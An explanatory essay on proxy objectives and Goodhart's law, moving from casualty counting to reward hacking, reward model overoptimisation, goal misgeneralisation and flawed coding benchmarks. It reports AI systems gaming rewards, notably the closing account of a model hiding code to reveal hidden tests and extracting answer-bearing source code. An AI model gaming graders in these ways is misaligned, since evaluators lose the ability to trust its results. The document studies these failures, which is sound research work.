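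The Intercept described a similar practice in the Drone Papers, leaked military documents that it published in October 2015. The military recorded people it had killed unintentionally as "enemy killed in action". The Intercept's anonymous source said the label stayed unless evidence emerged that a man had not been a fighter. The Pentagon declined to comment on classified reports. In July 2016 the US government released its own estimate of civilian deaths and denied that it treated all military-age men near a target as combatants. This denial is hard to reconcile with the officials' earlier accounts, and most of the names and evidence needed to check them are secret.

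Early in the war in Gaza, the Israeli army's figures for militants killed relied largely on commanders' statements, according to an official security source cited in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. One estimate from the army's Southern Command reached about 17,000 without a list of names. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The magazine had earlier reported that a battalion in Rafah listed about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, although an officer in the battalion testified that all but two were unarmed.

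Military intelligence kept a separate database of 47,653 named people whom it considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian obtained figures from it for a joint investigation in August 2025. By May 2025, the database listed 7,330 people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in total. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If all 8,900 were among them, the other 83% were not on the list.

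The investigation describes that 83% as civilians, which goes slightly beyond what the data show. Its sources said the database omitted fighters the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. If it missed 5,000 such people, the civilian share would be 74%. But the ministry's total was probably too low, and additional civilian deaths would raise the share. The sources also said the army based its list on captured documents, which the journalists could not check.

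When nobody can identify a man's body, commanders tend to count him as a militant, while the database leaves him out. The database is still better evidence than a commander's estimate, because it requires a name and, for each death recorded as certain, a specific piece of intelligence.

The Israeli army confirmed that the database existed. In its first statement to +972 Magazine and Local Call, it did not dispute the figures and described the count as a complex process that drew on many intelligence sources. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to rephrase its answer. It then said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but it did not explain what was wrong with them.

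## Proxies as training objectives

The NSA's courier detector scored phones but had no effect on how they moved. When a language model is trained on human ratings, the training changes the answers being rated, pushing the model towards whatever earns a higher rating. If the raters have a weakness, such as a liking for confident answers, the model will tend to learn to write answers that appeal to it.

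Suppose 20 of 1,000 existing answers are confident but wrong, and raters give all 20 top marks. A classifier trained on these marks will overrate those answers and others like them. A model trained to write answers that get top marks can do so by sounding confident on questions it can't answer correctly. Confident errors, which made up 2% of the existing answers, could then appear in the model's answers to nearly every hard question.

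A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training searches for policies that earn a higher proxy reward. *Proxy misspecification* is a gap between that reward and the intended goal, so that increasing the reward may not advance the goal. In classification, the error is in the labels. Training on a proxy reward also moves the policy towards cases where the reward and the goal differ.

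### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In the early 1970s, central banks set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

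Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on a few observations. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's explanation is that people change their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities may also change theirs, or overlook manipulation, to claim success.

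The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his warning that the more people rely on an indicator for social decisions, the more it will be subject to corruption and "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Campbell's version, the measure stops being informative, as in Goodhart's law, and the process it measures also gets worse.

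One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They defended themselves with the operationalist argument that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, expanding on Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017).

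In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest proxy values also selects for luck. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably be worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches tall in Garrabrant's example.

The *extremal* variant occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails at extreme ones. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play.

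In the *causal* variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises a measure of learning without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, training may reward length, and the answers get longer without getting better.

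The *adversarial* variant involves other people or systems with their own aims. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

These variants often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Choosing a proxy value that is high but not too far outside the familiar range can prevent an extremal failure, but it will not stop a teacher from altering grades. Keeping the measure secret may stop people from gaming it, though luck will still affect the results.

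*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant is only the ordinary error of an imperfect measure, and "beside the point of the Law". The objection is reasonable, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal has not collapsed, and the tallest candidate may still be the best choice for a team that knows only height. But the regressional variant is the easiest to calculate and gives a baseline for the more harmful ones.

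### How much of a high score is real

Let V be an answer's true value and U its proxy reward. (In the earlier algebra for medical spending, U meant the label error.) Suppose U = V + noise, where V and the noise are independent, normally distributed and average zero. The best estimate of V from U is then a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of U and V divided by the variance of U. Since the noise is independent of V, that covariance is just Var(V), so:

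E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(noise))

If V and the noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, so half the apparent gain is real. If the noise has three times the variance of V, only a quarter is real.

Choosing from more answers still helps. With both variances equal to 1, the best-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected value of about 1.8. For the best-scoring of 10,000, these rise to about 5.4 and 2.7. A developer who reads the score as the value will overestimate the answer by more in the second case but will still have a better answer.

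*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise in the scores. The correction doesn't change which answer comes first if every score is equally noisy, but it can if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an answer that scores 4 with a noise variance of 3 has an expected value of 1, while one that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5.

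### When extreme errors remove the gain

Normally distributed noise rarely produces very large errors. Heavy-tailed noise produces them more often, because the chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the noise is heavy-tailed, an enormous score most likely comes from a single enormous error rather than from a good answer with some luck.

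Suppose V is the same as before, but the noise is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². The average value of all answers is zero. Answers that score at least 3 have an average value of 0.84, so some selection helps. But the average falls to 0.21 for answers that score at least 10 and to 0.02 for those that score at least 100, so accepting only the very highest scores is hardly better than picking answers at random.

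Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain disappears in the limit when the noise is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that normal noise has only a weak effect. When the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, they find that the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top proxy values, as in the example.

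Developers who train language models on human ratings usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues write the objective as:

E[U(π)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the original one. The KL divergence measures how much their output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A developer might expect the penalty to keep the model from giving strange answers that score highly.

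When a reward has heavy-tailed errors, keeping a policy close to the original model may not stop it from earning a high reward without giving better answers. In the example, the original model gives an answer with an error above 10,000 only once in 100 million attempts. A policy that does so once in 1,000 attempts raises the average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.01, yet its other 999 answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, with an average reward as high and a divergence as small as one likes.

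They also proved that if the value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise the expected value without limit. They tested two open reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed.

This is decent evidence that those reward models do not have the heavy-tail problem. But the result also requires the error to be independent of the value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models do not meet this condition. Many policies earn a high reward and only some of them are harmful, so training might not find the harmful ones. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward, because a cap limits how much an error can raise the score.

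### Goals with parts left out

A proxy can correctly measure everything it includes and still cause harm because of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several attributes but reward a system for only some of them.

In their example, a company that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Total utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The company includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity takes effort. These figures, worked out from their formulas, show one path the system could take:

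| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system loses a little diversity and well-being but gains much more revenue and engagement, and everyone is better off. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy lowers total utility. A company that tracked only the proxy would still see steady improvement throughout. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers total utility by about 1.9.

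Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome can be much worse than in this table, where the omitted attributes stop at zero. Their theorem requires that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which can happen when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or rising costs. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level.

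The word "eventually" matters because a company that stopped at the second row would get the best possible result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to keep a system running safely. The system could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people could keep updating the proxy to include whatever they care about most at the time, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to respond.

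Both remedies require knowledge that the designers may lack. The company left out well-being because it was hard to measure, so the company might not notice that well-being had changed.

### Proxies that no change of policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy is safe regardless of the route that training takes. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) for the expected total of the proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

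J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable. Even though this proxy leaves out the kitchen, the robot can never earn more points by switching to a set of rooms that leaves the owner worse off.

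That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin and cleans either the attic or nothing. On average, it earns half a point and the owner gets half a clean room. If it always cleans only the kitchen instead, it earns nothing and the owner gets one clean room. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Across all stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with set probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or at least one gives every policy the same total. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Small changes to the probabilities can replace a little of one action with a little of another in almost any proportion. Unless the two rewards imply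 the same trade-offs between actions, some such change raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best possible proxy reward does not avoid the problem.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict that any particular training run will go wrong. One bad pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if training would never reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because the robot could stop washing dishes and solve climate change. A trivial loss of true reward also counts as much as a disaster.

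They admit that the definition is "arguably too strict", yet conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized". The theorem does not fully support this conclusion, since a moderate amount of training on a hackable reward may still improve a system. Their advice to limit the optimisation or the available policies, and to validate the resulting policy before using it, is better supported.

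### Narrower guarantees

Later work has looked for weaker forms of safety. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement of unhackability too restrictive. It argues that optimising a measure that was never a reasonable proxy should not count as reward hacking, and that a definition needs a threshold that the true reward must fall below. This fits ordinary usage better, because few people would call it hacking if training improved a system without making it the best possible one, but the definition requires someone to choose the threshold.

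If a system can choose only from a finite list of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues presented a theorem that such a proxy always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition. If each policy is plotted as a point recording how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only put them in the right order, put them in the wrong order or rate them equally, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, hackable or constant.

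*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also covers systems that choose actions by planning rather than by trial and error. These systems use a learned model of the world to predict the result of each action, and can choose a bad action because the model wrongly predicts a good result. The paper proves an impossibility result similar to the one for all stochastic policies, but finds no counterpart to the guarantee for finite lists.

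*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy and the true reward are not hackable relative to two policies, the one that maximises the repaired proxy and a reference policy. If the maximising policy scores higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. This would help a developer decide whether to replace an existing system. But training may stop before it reaches the maximum, and the guarantee does not cover the policies it produces before then.

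Another open problem is how to avoid the independence assumption that limits the positive results of Kwa and colleagues. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation without this assumption.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Training has to reduce a complicated goal to a simple score, so very different behaviours can receive the same reward. For example, a flawed checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated one equal marks. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis usefully describes how a proxy loses information, but the paper's claim that reward hacking is an "inevitable consequence" is too strong. The theorems allow safe optimisation when errors are light-tailed and independent, when the system does not change the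 attributes that the proxy omits, or when it has only a few policies to choose from.

### A correct reward and the wrong aim

A system can also learn to pursue the wrong aim even when its reward is correct. Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching its charger, and in every training house the charger is beside a window. In a new house the charger is in the hallway, but the robot steers skilfully around the furniture and stops at a window. It has learned to go to windows, which earned the same reward as going to the charger throughout training.

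In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term for systems that perform well in training but competently pursue an undesired goal in new situations. They stress that this can happen even when the specification is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations and compared the problem to classifiers that rely on unreliable features, such as a model that recognises cows by the grass behind them.

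Developers can tell the two problems apart by applying the training reward to the bad behaviour. If stopping at the window earned a reward, the reward was misspecified. Otherwise, the reward was right and the robot learned a different aim. In the charger example, developers could fix the problem by training the robot in houses with chargers in various places, but not by rewriting the reward.

Making a system more capable can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a system with the wrong goal will be better at reaching it if it plans more accurately. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, competently answered questions its developers had not intended it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. The paper mentions a conjecture that this happened because the model had learned an unintended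 goal, rather than because the reward was misspecified.

That is hard to settle. If the reward would have been high for helpful answers about crime, it was misspecified. If it would have been low, but training included too few such questions for the model to learn this, the conjecture may be right. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among concepts "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking, but treating the two terms as synonyms would hide whether the developers should change the reward or the training examples.

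### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

Classifiers and optimisers are both scored on how well they agree with a recorded proxy. In the Oracle Test, developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly. They can therefore apply a similar test to an optimiser by imagining the policy with the highest possible proxy reward and asking what it would do.

Random errors in a proxy affect prediction and optimisation differently. When a model learns average costs from hospital bills, billing clerks' typing mistakes can cancel out. But if a hospital searches 10,000 bills for the highest one, it may well find a typing mistake. An optimiser also searches for the highest value, so errors that would cancel out across ordinary cases can determine which case it chooses.

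A more powerful model of medical spending still only predicts spending, but a more powerful optimiser may find high-scoring behaviour that a weaker one could not. Its gap between proxy and goal can therefore grow even though the reward stays the same. The harm then depends on both the system's capability and how common the badly scored cases were in the original data.

Omissions can also do more damage when a system maximises a proxy instead of just predicting it. The hiring model that predicts sales merely overlooks an applicant's skill at training colleagues, but a system that assigns staff's working hours to maximise sales could eliminate the time they spend training colleagues.

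The contrast is weaker when people use a classifier's scores to select extreme cases. The NSA's model didn't change anyone's movements, but looking only at the 500 highest-scoring phones out of 55 million can still favour phones whose scores have large errors. Selection alone is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures.

People can also do the optimising, as the students did when they kept rewriting their essays to get high scores from an automatic marker that only predicted grades. A classifier can also influence the outcomes it predicts without anyone intending it, as when the bank's interest rates affected whether customers paid late.

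A correction to a proxy is easier to evaluate when the cases stay the same. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare their new label with the old one on the same patients' records. A developer who stops rewarding long answers can also rescore the old answers, but the retrained model will write new ones, which may score well because of a different error in the proxy.

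## What optimisation does to reward models and automatic graders

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so AI companies train one model to predict which answers people will prefer and use its predictions to reward another model. For programming tasks, a computer can run the code and check whether it passes a set of tests, which seems simpler. In both cases, training or testing can push a model towards answers that score well without being good. Researchers have measured the extent of this problem, and companies have found it in their own systems.

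### From a rater's choice to a reward

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people reading two answers to the same question and choosing the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which reads an answer and outputs a single number. The usual method turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

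Here r is the reward model's score. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model.

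The rater's choice of answer, perhaps made after a minute's reading, is a proxy label for which answer is better. If raters can't check legal citations, they may prefer an answer with an invented citation to an honest answer without one. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score invented citations highly, and the language model then learns to invent more of them.

Wang and colleagues write that raters often favour an authoritative tone and neat formatting, and that a model can easily produce more of both. In an early OpenAI experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so.

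Some developers replace the human raters with another language model, which is much cheaper. The reward then depends on one model's predictions of what people want, and the model in training can learn to exploit errors in those predictions.

### The point where true reward falls

Measuring the damage requires the true reward, which developers normally don't have. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure how the gold score changed.

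They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the unchanged model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

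The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how quickly the true reward improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The true reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and then falls. With best-of-n, it returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can calculate the curve for any number of answers, n. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

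| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Here the true reward peaks at about 150 answers, but the proxy score keeps improving. A developer who saw only the proxy score might continue to 60,000 answers.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the gold scores well, which is stronger evidence than fitting a curve to all the results afterwards. They found that larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons did.

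The researchers think the true reward fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. With independent, normally distributed noise alone, the true reward would have kept rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48). From 30,000, it picked an answer that defined a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", and the gold score rose to 0.55.

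The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, although most people would say that the sponge was the right answer. The researchers' main stated limitation is that the gold model is a proxy for human judgement. Their curves measure how a small reward model departs from a large one. They don't include the large model's errors in predicting human judgements, or errors in the judgements themselves.

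### When a larger model does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied hand-written rewards. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulations (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game) and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

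In one traffic simulation, software controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The goal was short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks merged their cars normally, while large ones stopped them on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway never had to slow down. If 19 cars drive at 60 miles an hour and one is stationary, the average speed is 57. If letting that car in slows all 20 to 55, the average drops to 55, so the proxy is higher when the car stays on the slip road.

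Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually rise together does not reliably catch this. In most of the cases where Pan and colleagues checked, the two were positively correlated, yet the true reward still fell as the networks grew. Of the cases they checked, only the traffic example had a negative correlation.

The insulin simulation is a less clear case. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the point of view of a patient with little money and used the cost of treatment as the true reward, but a patient with good insurance might call it a success.

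*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found no such effect of size. Its larger language model gained less from optimisation, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both sizes. The paper compared only two sizes, though, and neither model was capable enough to search for ways to exploit its reward model.

### Clicks and what people value

Recommendation systems get their labels from user behaviour. They treat clicks or watch time as a measure of what the user values, then choose videos or posts that increase that measure. Pan and colleagues cite research reporting that YouTube's emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction.

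Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the proxy on Twitter by comparing posts from its engagement-based ranking with the latest posts from the accounts each user followed. The ranking showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it had chosen for them. They had engaged with this kind of post, so the label accurately recorded their behaviour, but it was a poor measure of what they wanted to see.

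Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but may have increased content that agreed with users' existing views. Survey answers are also a proxy, because people may sincerely ask for posts that do them little good.

### Later work on preference training

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for true reward and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these direct methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

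*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward as a weighted mixture of an answer's true acceptability and an irrelevant feature that raters liked. If the weights are 60% and 40%, a plain answer with an acceptability of 0.9 and none of the feature scores 0.54, while a flashy answer with an acceptability of 0.5 and the full feature scores 0.70. Training on this reward makes the flashy answer more common, so average acceptability falls even though acceptability has the larger weight.

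How much optimisation a reward model can bear should depend on how much data it learned from. The 2022 experiments didn't find a clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Moving further from the starting model helps until the KL divergence, K, reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The d of the earlier curves is √K. Beyond that point, the data can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks making the answers worse.

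Aouad and colleagues tested the formula's prediction about data using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, with the number of comparisons, M, ranging from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, it would be only about 40% larger at the top of that range than at the bottom. The formula fitted their results very well, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of steeply diminishing returns than of the exact formula. They have not tested the formula on human preferences.

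### Language models in small grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into simple grid puzzles. The model receives an observed reward, while a separate hidden reward records whether it did what the designers wanted. In the Boat Race puzzle, a boat should complete laps of a track and gets points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also collect points by moving back and forth over one arrow.

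They trained four versions of the open model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly on both scores, without the gap that appeared later. After training, the two largest versions settled on moving back and forth in Boat Race, which earned them about 22 points of observed reward and about zero hidden reward. Completing laps would have earned about 50.

Neither a longer record of past moves nor more precise credit for individual moves prevented this kind of failure in the puzzles tested. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed it. Rewarding randomness didn't help at a low setting, and the models produced gibberish at a high one.

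Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, since the models immediately find an easy source of points and never try anything else. That explanation fits Boat Race, where full laps would also have earned more observed reward. It fits less well in another puzzle, Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns the most observed reward, so a model that explored perfectly would still take it unless the designers changed the reward.

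The models might also have done badly because nobody told them what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao tested this on a much larger model that they had not trained. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden reward in Boat Race from about −9 to 22, but a version of the same model that reasons at length before acting reached 48 without being told. Clear instructions helped a lot but didn't solve the problem. Training could work well when the observed reward matched the goal. For example, all four sizes of trained model learned to cope with a puzzle in which the position of the lava changed.

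The puzzles also show why a good hidden score needs checking. In one puzzle, the reasoning model scored almost perfectly for not resisting being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect.

### When passing the tests counts as solving the task

Developers also train models on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with a test suite. The program, or *grader*, doesn't mark tone or formatting, but it checks only what its designers thought to check. According to Wang and colleagues, a model that can edit files may be able to rewrite the tests.

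SWE-bench Verified, for two years one of the most widely used measures of AI coding ability, shows how hard it is to write a fair grader. It has 500 problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and its fix must pass all the hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

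OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the full benchmark.

In about 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gave the function another name failed. In about 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults.

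A model can pass such tests if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. OpenAI's model and its rivals' models could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions word for word. If all 82 flawed problems were unsolvable without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further progress on the benchmark could therefore come largely from models memorising more of the answers.

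OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model often failed them, which was a sensible way to find tests that reject good code. Models easily pass tests that accept bad code, so this selection would tend to miss those tests, and the 16% is therefore a minimum.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

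These figures imply that some passes came from broken tasks. Removing the 249 broken tasks leaves 482, or 66% of the total, so a model with a pass rate of 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Some broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered this the most common flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%.

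The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

For a while, passing the hidden tests was almost the working definition of solving a software problem. Companies announced new models with these scores, and nobody routinely read the code to see whether a repair that failed the tests was in fact correct. Expert auditors eventually overruled the tests, but only after several large rounds of review.

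### Three scores for one model

A grader can also score honest work correctly and still be easy to cheat. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

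METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
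|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. By that measure, the model was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate could understate its ability. Counting cheating as success defines success as whatever the grader accepts. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

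METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different test might have found less cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

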